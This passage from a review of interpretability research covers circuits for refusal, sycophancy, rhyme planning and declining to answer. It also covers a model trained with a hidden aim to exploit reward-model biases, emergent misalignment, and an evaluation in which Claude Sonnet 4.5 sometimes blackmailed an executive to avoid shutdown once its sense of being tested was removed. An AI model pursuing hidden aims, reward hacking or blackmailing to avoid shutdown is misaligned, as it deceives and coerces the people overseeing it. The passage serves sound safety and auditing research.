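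Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have even more opportunity to switch between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B could lead it into or out of a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the refusal signal in reasoning models drops sharply on harmful prompts but not on benign ones, and traces the drop to a small share of attention heads. A circuit that explains the refusal signal at the end of the prompt would not explain why the signal later falls.

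A direct test would be to ablate the reconstruction circuit, restore the refusal value on the prompt alone and let the model write its full response. If refusals returned at nearly their normal rate, the value at the end of the prompt would be enough to make the model refuse. If they returned only when the researcher also restored the value at each new token, the model would have to keep producing that value as it wrote, and the circuit would need to include the components that do this.

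## Circuits behind sycophancy and lying

The sycophancy circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show which edges carry the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, but not whether the model detects a user's mistake before agreeing with it. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, sets out two accounts of what might have happened inside the model:

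- **Blind agreement.** The model has learned to please users and does not distinguish their correct beliefs from their incorrect ones.
- **Registered but overridden.** The model detects the error as it would in any other false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

If a model agrees with a user's false claim because it doesn't detect the error, training has to teach it to detect errors. If it already detects the error but agrees anyway, researchers could monitor the internal signal for the error or strengthen that signal's effect on the reply.

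Some agreement may fit neither account. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be updating rationally. Rational updating is most plausible when the model was initially unsure of the answer.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey's single-author preprint argues that models detect the error and agree anyway. It covers twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads twice, using different trivia questions each time.

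In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposed an answer to a question and asked "Am I correct?" The answer was wrong in half of the prompts and right in the rest. In the lying prompts, the model had to label a statement as true or false. "Lying" here refers only to a signal in the residual stream that distinguishes false statements from true ones. Pandey makes no claim about intent, and a model that correctly labels a statement as false still has this signal.

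The importance of a head *h* is the length of the difference between its average outputs on the two halves of a set of prompts:

$$w_h = \left\| \bar{o}_h(\text{false}) - \bar{o}_h(\text{true}) \right\|$$

Suppose a head's output has only two dimensions and averages (4, 5) when the claim is false and (1, 1) when it is true. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

Pandey then compared the top heads from the two rankings. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for lying. Two random sets of 15 heads would share about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell to 5 of 15 when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that did not require judging correctness.

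This overlap is good evidence that models detect a false claim similarly whether a user believes it or it stands alone. It is weaker evidence about agreement with the user, because both rankings compare prompts with false claims to prompts with true ones, not replies in which the model gave in to replies in which it corrected the user. A model that corrected every mistake could show the same overlap.

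Some of the overlap may also come from preparing a negative answer, which a false claim calls for in both tasks. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. The refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues studied was similarly ambiguous.

A third task helps to distinguish these possibilities. Pandey told seven of the models to act as a dishonest assistant and assert a wrong answer, and compared this with instructions to be honest. The top heads for this task still overlapped with those for sycophancy far more than expected by chance, but the overlap was 40 per cent or less in five of the seven models.

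Pandey also used path patching to compare the connections between heads. Across 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B, each edge's effect on the sycophancy task correlated with its effect on the true-or-false task at 0.993. The correlations were similarly high in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The two tasks therefore seem to share connections as well as heads, at least in these two models.

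### Silencing the shared heads

To find out what the shared heads do, Pandey set the output of all 13 in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model then agreed with wrong users 81 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements rose only from 69 to 70 per cent.

The heads therefore normally help this model to disagree with a user. But the model can judge a statement without them, so it must have another way of detecting errors. The heads seem to pass on a judgement computed by earlier components. They attend to much the same tokens whether the claim is true or false, and the information about correctness is already present at those positions. A complete circuit would have to include the components that produce this information.

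Results from other models are less consistent. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered its rate of agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true, so this is weak evidence about whether the model kept its knowledge.

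Another experiment also complicates the result for Gemma. Pandey ablated every attention head in the model, then restored the shared heads one at a time. Restoring just two returned agreement with wrong users to its normal level. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced agreement on 41 per cent of prompts, compared with 1 per cent in the intact model. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy, but a model with almost no working attention is so damaged that its agreement may have little to do with pleasing the user. In Gemma, agreement rose when only the shared heads were missing and also when only they were present, so their effect must depend on the rest of the model.

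Removing the heads had no clear effect in the largest models Pandey tested this way. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages raised agreement by 3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17). In Llama-3.3-70B, the rise was 3 points.

Pandey suggests that other components in Llama-3.1-70B compensate for the missing heads, which is plausible given the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Pandey's explanation for Llama-3.3-70B is that the model agreed with wrong users only 3.5 per cent of the time, so the rate had little room to change. This is less convincing, because the rate could still rise, and it rose by 27 percentage points when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream instead.

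Pandey also patched the shared heads in both Llama models with their activations from prompts with right answers. This restored about 13 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while patching random heads restored almost none. The shared heads therefore carry some of the signal in large models, but most of the effect comes from elsewhere.

### What training changes

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but different post-training. Pandey used the pair as a natural experiment.

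| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top 72 heads shared with lying | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement when the direction is removed | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The behaviour became about ten times rarer, but most of the shared heads remained. Pandey concludes that training "masks but does not remove" the circuit, and that a prompt might therefore bring the behaviour back.

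But the heads respond to false claims, and a model needs to detect false claims to correct them, so we should not expect training that makes a model correct users more often to remove the heads. It might instead make the reply depend more on their signal, which would also explain why removing the direction has a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Even without the direction, that model agrees with wrong users about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for the older model, so training must have changed something else as well.

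Pandey then trained two smaller models to be less sycophantic using direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred reply corrected users who were wrong and agreed with those who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

After training, probes for detecting a user's error still recognised false statements almost as well as before. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Scores changed even less in control models trained on shuffled preferences. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic without a large change in how it represents errors. However, the training rewarded the models for treating right and wrong users differently, so it encouraged them to keep representing errors.

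Neither experiment identifies the components that produce agreement, so neither can show whether the newer model still has them. To test for a hidden tendency to agree, a researcher would have to find those components in the older model and check whether they still work in the newer one.

### Shared heads with different directions

Earlier studies had found less in common between truth and sycophancy. Pandey reports that truth probes scored only 0.59 to 0.62 when Ying and colleagues applied them to sycophancy in chat models, and that Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between the truth and sycophancy directions. Other researchers took these results as evidence for separate mechanisms.

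Pandey argues that the earlier probes had learned task-specific details as well as what the tasks share. In the reverse test, probes trained on sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It is unclear whether Pandey's argument explains the earlier results. Pandey describes the successful probes in one place as using only the shared part of the activations, and in another as trained on the full residual stream. Pandey also attributes the results of Genadi and colleagues to differences in prompt format, but Pandey's own two main tasks also differ in format.

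Two tasks can use the same heads without using the same direction in those heads' outputs. The output of the invented head from earlier changes by (3, 4) when a user's claim is false. Suppose it also changes by (−4, 3) between prompts that agree and disagree with an opinion. Both changes have length 5, so the head ranks equally high for both tasks. But the changes are at right angles, so a later component that reads one of them would not respond to the other.

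For contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza," Pandey found that some of the top heads for opinions in five models were also top heads for both factual tasks, but the opinion direction was almost at right angles to the direction for factual errors. Silencing the shared heads had small effects that differed between models, so these heads are not a general switch for agreement. Silencing them pushed Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement and made Llama-3.3-70B agree 6.5 points less often.

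Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that the relationship between sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions depends on the model. They wrote conversations in which the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant declined to agree, and the user pushed back. They then compared activations at the end of replies that gave in and replies that did not. This comparison captures sycophancy more directly than Pandey's comparison of prompts.

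In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. Consistent with this, steering with a direction from one type worked about equally well on the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. Applying two separate directions to Llama lowered opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, while a combined direction lowered it only to 14 per cent before too many replies became unclear.

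These results show that the separation between facts and opinions is not a general property of language models. They don't directly contradict Pandey's results, because the models and the comparisons differ.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues divided sycophancy differently, extracting directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant."

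In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat in the last layers. The model seems to form a general signal for agreement first and distinguish false claims from true ones later. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

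Steering along the direction for agreement with false claims had little effect on agreement with true claims or on praise. In Qwen3-30B, it changed how often the model agreed with false claims by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest side effect averaged 1 point. Steering was still selective, though less so, on harder questions about common misconceptions.

The finding that models represent agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one supports the view that they detect the error, since the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true. But the main experiments left out questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, and on those it may well agree without detecting the error.

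Earlier researchers controlled sycophancy with a single direction, which is possible even if sycophancy has several. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction extracted from mixed examples partly overlaps with each of the separate directions, so adding it shifts several behaviours at once. Successful steering with a single direction is therefore not evidence for a single mechanism.

### Three modes that look alike in text

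Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose a finer division into three modes: agreement out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They wrote a description of a person for each mode and had Gemma-2-9B play that person in 948 situations. In one, a doctor praises a patient who has private worries about her treatment. In all three modes, the model accepted the praise and didn't mention the worries.

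GPT-4o-mini then tried to identify which description had produced each reply. It had five options, because Jain and colleagues also included a neutral person and one who avoids sycophancy. It was right 57.8 per cent of the time overall, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. For the conflict-avoiding mode, it was right only 18.7 per cent of the time. A probe on the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

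A probe could have achieved the perfect score by recognising the description of the person that the model had just read. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 situations without descriptions and trained new probes, which separated the three modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a vulnerable friend for warmth or a hostile colleague for conflict avoidance, so these probes could have recognised the situation rather than the mode.

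A stricter test is to train a probe on activations from the prompts with descriptions and apply it to the situations without them. At layer 18 its accuracy was 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three modes. After Jain and colleagues corrected for the overall shift that the descriptions cause, accuracy rose to 58.3 per cent at layer 18 and was 81.7 per cent at layer 22. The corrected results suggest that the two sets of activations have something in common, but they are much weaker evidence for distinct modes than the perfect separation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may reflect regularities in the text, and they do not claim that the model feels warmth or fear.

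### Can shared heads and distinct modes both be right?

The findings are compatible because a head can write different information on different prompts. Ablations by Jain and colleagues show that the modes mostly share their heads, although the paper's abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry". Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the ten most important heads together had less than 5 per cent of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

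Nobody has yet shown that these are the heads that Pandey found. Pandey used short factual questions, while most of the situations in the other study have no single right answer. A researcher could repeat both studies on the same model, rank the heads separately for factual agreement, opinions, praise and each proposed mode, and then silence each set. If silencing one set changed all of these behaviours, they would share a mechanism in a stronger sense. If it changed only factual agreement, the overlap would mean little more than that some heads are active in many tasks.

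### From a registered error to agreement

The largest gap in the registered-but-overridden account is that researchers have not found the step at which a model that has detected an error goes on to agree. They have found signals for the error and directions that change the reply.

Researchers can look for this step by applying the final output matrix to the residual stream at each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Pandey did this for replies that agreed with wrong users and replies that corrected them. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the two groups peaked before the final layer and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as detection followed by an override, similar to an effect other researchers found when heads copy false labels from a prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the difference was greatest at the final layer.

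Even in the smaller models, a difference between the groups doesn't show that the model favoured correcting the user before it agreed. It might have detected the error more strongly on the prompts where it went on to correct it. To demonstrate an override, a researcher would have to show that, on the same prompt, the middle layers favour a correction and the final layers favour agreement.

MLP layers probably help determine whether a model agrees. Pandey removed 16 of them from Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time. Most removals changed the output of the shared heads, but the size of this change did not predict the effect on agreement. Removing some late layers had a large effect on the reply but hardly changed the heads' output, and removing layer 70 moved the reply in the opposite direction from removing layer 78. Agreement in this model therefore seems to depend on several routes that partly counteract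 each other.

A more direct test would use pairs of prompts on which the error signal is equally strong but the model corrects one user and agrees with the other. Patching later components between the two prompts would show which components change the outcome. The test could start with the transmission circuit for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found it by instructing the model to be sycophantic, and the model might use a different circuit when it agrees with a user's mistake.

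It is also unclear how many mechanisms the word "sycophancy" covers. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one type of failure with its own pattern of internal disruption. There is fairly strong evidence that praise and factual agreement are separate, but agreeing with users about facts and agreeing with their opinions seem to share a direction in some models and not in others. This affects how researchers should judge attempts to reduce sycophancy. Pandey's preference training, for example, used only trivia questions, so its success doesn't show whether the models also became less likely to flatter users or adopt their opinions.

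## Circuits behind planning, admitting ignorance and hidden goals

Attribution graphs can sometimes reveal intermediate steps like the one not yet found for sycophancy, although each graph covers only one token of one response. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study how models plan ahead in verse, decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and pursue aims they conceal.

### Planning a rhyme

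Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, which is what the researchers expected. The graph for "rabbit" instead had these steps:

1. Features active at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
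2. At the line break, before the second line begins, the rhyme features activate features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features activate others that promote the word itself.

The planned word also affects the words before it. The graph for "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which activate features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced wording that led towards "habit".

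To find where the plan matters, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the "green" feature simply promoted the word "green", strengthening it should have had more effect just before the end of the line.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The injected word can override the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These results are strong evidence that the features control the ending, but they show little about how the model normally chooses between two words that both rhyme.

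Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans. The rhyme features can also be imprecise. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the features that models use to find a rhyme for "bent". Some promote words ending in "-ent", but others promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". The models may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rhyme feature into pieces.

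### A default of not answering

A model trained only to continue text will usually guess when it lacks a fact. Haiku chose pickleball when it had to complete a sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, but when a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Later training must therefore have added something that prevents the guess.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features generally active in chats activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" features and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears. The name of a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer.

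The researchers tested this account by changing the features on several questions.

| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | No refusal |
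| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper he didn't write | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually a refusal |

The Karpathy question is the only one where the model made up an answer without any intervention. Karpathy is a well-known researcher, and his name weakly activated the "known answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. The model seems to have answered because the name was familiar. Batson, one of the study's authors, is less well known, and his name didn't activate those features.

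This explanation is plausible, but the intervention on the Karpathy question is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Suppressing the same features also made the model less certain about Jordan, whom it had answered correctly about. The features therefore help determine whether the model answers, but we can't tell from one case how often they cause invented answers. A researcher could compare the features' activity across many right and wrong answers about equally famous people.

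The third row of the table is also a problem for the account, which predicts that activating the "unfamiliar name" features will make a refusal more likely. Most of the other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Independent evidence supports the existence of these features. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities in open models. Steering with these features could make a model refuse a question or invent an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also described what activates the features and how they affect the reply.

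### An aim that is active in every chat

The third case is a model that Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained to have a hidden aim. They gave it invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

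Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model using ordinary text and the invented documents, but no chats. In that text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, and the feature was active on all of them. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poetry. Five related features were each active on 19 to 100 per cent of the chats and on at most 3 per cent of the same texts without the format.

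The attribution graphs suggest that the aim affects replies through the bias features. Features that detect the chat format activate these bias features, which combine with features for the topic to promote the biased behaviour. The researchers tested this by suppressing the bias features.

| Behaviour | Practised in training? | Normally | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
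| Advising a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 if they see a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for soup, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The soup question shows that one behaviour can have two causes. The bias features contributed only weakly to "Chocolate". Most of the support came from general cooking features, which had become directly linked to the word. Training had apparently produced a fixed habit alongside the general aim. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, so a successful intervention doesn't show which cause is strongest.

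An aim that is active in every chat is relatively easy to find. The researchers also knew what the aim was, and the model's training data included documents that described it. An aim that arose in training without such documents might not correspond to one recognisable feature, or might become active only in rare situations.

### Character traits as directions

Research on a model's character has mostly found directions in its activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts in two open chat models. For each trait, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations over replies that didn't show the trait from the average over replies that did. Adding this direction to the model's activations strengthened the trait. How far the activations at the end of a prompt lay along the direction also helped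 to predict how strongly the reply would show the trait. When further training changed a trait, the model's activations tended to shift along that trait's direction.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly malicious after narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious replies about unrelated subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare features before and after this training. One feature that became more active also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model made the replies malicious, and suppressing it in the retrained model made them less malicious.

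Both studies found variables that control character, but neither traced a circuit. Persona directions don't yet have an equivalent of the reconstruction and transmission circuits for refusal. The three cases from Lindsey and colleagues come closer to circuits because their graphs show what activates the important features and what those features affect. The graphs are still incomplete. The couplet graph, for instance, is computed with attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why heads near the end of the line attend to the line break where the plan is stored.

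### Representations a model can report and reason with

Planned words and unspoken judgements may belong to a wider class of representations that a model can both put into words and use in reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for such representations. Its title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read.

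To find such representations, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one $t'$, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

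Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling it and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. Pandey's method of applying the output matrix directly is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from the way one prompt uses the concept.

The J-lens assigns each token a direction at every layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

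The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". Similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

The J-lens also supports the earlier finding that a model plans rhymes in advance, this time in a newer model and without a transcoder. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 normally ends the next line with "coming fight", and "fight" appears in the J-lens at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" in the model's activations changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

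Many other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position. In its strongest form, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected simple classification.

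Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to study dispositions. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens as the model reads the emails. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words and had the model write 180 full replies. It said the situation was a test in 3 per cent of the replies, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, up from none. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for the model's good behaviour, but probably not the main one, because it still declined to blackmail the executive in 93 per cent of the replies.

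They also applied the J-lens to the model with the hidden aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even at the start of its reply to "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the aim. This agrees with the finding that the aim is active in every chat. However, the researchers counted those two words because they already knew the aim. Someone who didn't know it would have had to notice them among more common entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

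Such words need careful interpretation. A related experiment used a model trained first on documents about cheating at coding tasks and then on the tasks themselves, where it learned to cheat. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens on ordinary coding requests after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating. At that stage, they may have reflected what the model had read more than what it was disposed to do.

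### Objections to the workspace account

The link between the J-space and a model's output is partly built into the method, because the researchers calculated the J-lens from effects on that output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their best answer is a test on 90 two-step questions. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, although it accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the outside part worked in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

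A word's absence from the J-lens is harder to interpret. The main version has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Swaps worked poorly for number words, possibly because the model does simple calculations outside the workspace or represents small numbers in directions that the J-lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not use the J-space. An auditor therefore can't treat a harmless set of J-lens words as evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

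The comparison with the brain is also limited. Global workspace theory describes separate processors that compete for access to the workspace and receive its contents through recurrent loops. A transformer has no obviously separate processors and computes each token in one pass from first layer to last. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has many of the same functions as the workspace.

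Anthropic invited several experts to respond to the comparison, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their involvement probably made the comparison more careful, but it also means that their commentary isn't a fully independent check on the finished work.

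None of this establishes whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, reaches the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space content, Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness in more mechanical language. But it also described other people's feelings more mechanically, so the change may reflect how the model writes about experience in general.

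### Dispositions that last for thousands of tokens

An aim or a character trait can influence a conversation of thousands of tokens, and researchers would need a separate attribution graph for each token. They would also have to know which tokens to examine. In the reply about law schools, the model gave an ordinary list before it mentioned 9-1-1, and Lindsey and colleagues could trace the first word of that advice because they had already read the reply.

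It is also unclear how a disposition persists. A transformer processes each new token from the first layer, so it has to recompute the disposition or retrieve it from earlier positions. The hidden aim may persist because the chat format, which is always present, activates the same features each time. A trait that develops gradually during a conversation would need another explanation.

The J-space doesn't seem to hold information for long. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-lens at any comma. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. Attention heads could bring such information back when needed. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of heads that seem to specialise in moving J-space content between positions. Silencing them reduced the rate at which the model could report an injected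 concept from 54 to 9 per cent, but changed its most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions. A researcher could silence these heads partway through a long conversation to test whether they help maintain a trait.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to 12 conversations, each roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, in which the assistant gradually departs from its usual character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly among the lens's readings at the start of the assistant's turns. But a different model wrote the conversations, so the readings show how Sonnet 4.5 represents such a change when it reads one, not what would cause its own character to change.

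As with the Dallas graph, even a complete explanation of one response might not describe a general tendency. The researchers checked the hidden-aim features on 100 chats and injected planned words into 25 poems, but they studied only one invented answer that the model gave without intervention.

More examples would help only if researchers could tell whether a mechanism was absent or their method had failed to detect it. For the poems in which no planned word appeared, they could apply both a transcoder and the J-lens to the same model. If the J-lens found a planned word and swapping it changed the line, the transcoder must have missed the plan. If neither method found a planned word, the model may have written the line without a plan, although both methods could have missed one.

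## Circuits that belong to more than one kind

A disposition may have no machinery of its own. Some unwanted behaviour comes from attention heads that only copy.

### Copying wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification tasks with wrongly labelled examples. In their toy task, the prompt labels several vegetables "sport" and then asks for the label of another vegetable. As the prompt included more wrong examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered "sport" more often, so it was imitating the examples and not just making more random errors.

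Halawi and colleagues applied the output matrix at each layer to see where this happens. Accuracy with right and wrong examples was similar until about layer 13 and then diverged. With wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4 per cent over 14 datasets, but rose to 47.7 per cent when they removed everything after layer 16. The late layers must therefore have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least about a tenth of the prompts. This is clearer evidence of an override than Pandey found for sycophancy, because it compares layers on the same prompts.

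Removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers, but removing only the late MLP layers hardly helped. Halawi and colleagues used the toy task to identify five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Silencing these heads narrowed the gap in accuracy between prompts with right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 datasets, while silencing five random heads had little effect.

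The heads count as an algorithmic circuit because they match a class and copy its label on tasks that were not used to find them. The case for a behavioural circuit is weaker. Imitating mistakes looks like a disposition, but the researchers scored only one label per prompt, so they did not show that the same heads make a model continue faulty code with more faulty code. Removing the heads also left more than half of the accuracy gap. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late attention heads did not raise accuracy when the prompt contained wrong examples.

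The division helps separate these two claims, but the heads don't fit a single label, because whether their copying is bad behaviour depends on whether the examples are right.

### Copying that passes for calculation

Small models solve word problems much better when they write out the steps, which suggests that they calculate the answer from those steps. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested this on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Liu edited solutions such as "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30", placed them at the start of the model's reply, added the marker that comes before a final answer, and let the model complete it. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer on problems it had originally solved. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

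| Written solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Steps and answer wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps right, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No written solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Wrong steps made almost no difference if the solution still contained the right answer. A solution with a wrong answer was worse than one with no answer. When "30" was changed to "41", Qwen usually answered 41, but it could sometimes work out 30 when the solution stopped at 36.

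Whether a model copies a number depends on the wording around it as well as its position. When Liu added a wrong number after the right one and presented it as the answer, Qwen and Llama copied it 87 to 95 per cent of the time. They copied a bare number in the same place only 45 and 26 per cent of the time. Gemma copied only 12 to 19 per cent of wrong numbers on the problems where Liu could run this test.

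The effect was also weaker in two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B copied the added number 9.5 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5 and 31.7 per cent. Both still depended heavily on finding the right answer in the text, so they also seem to copy but to be better at rejecting wrong numbers. Two models are too few to establish that the effect weakens with size.

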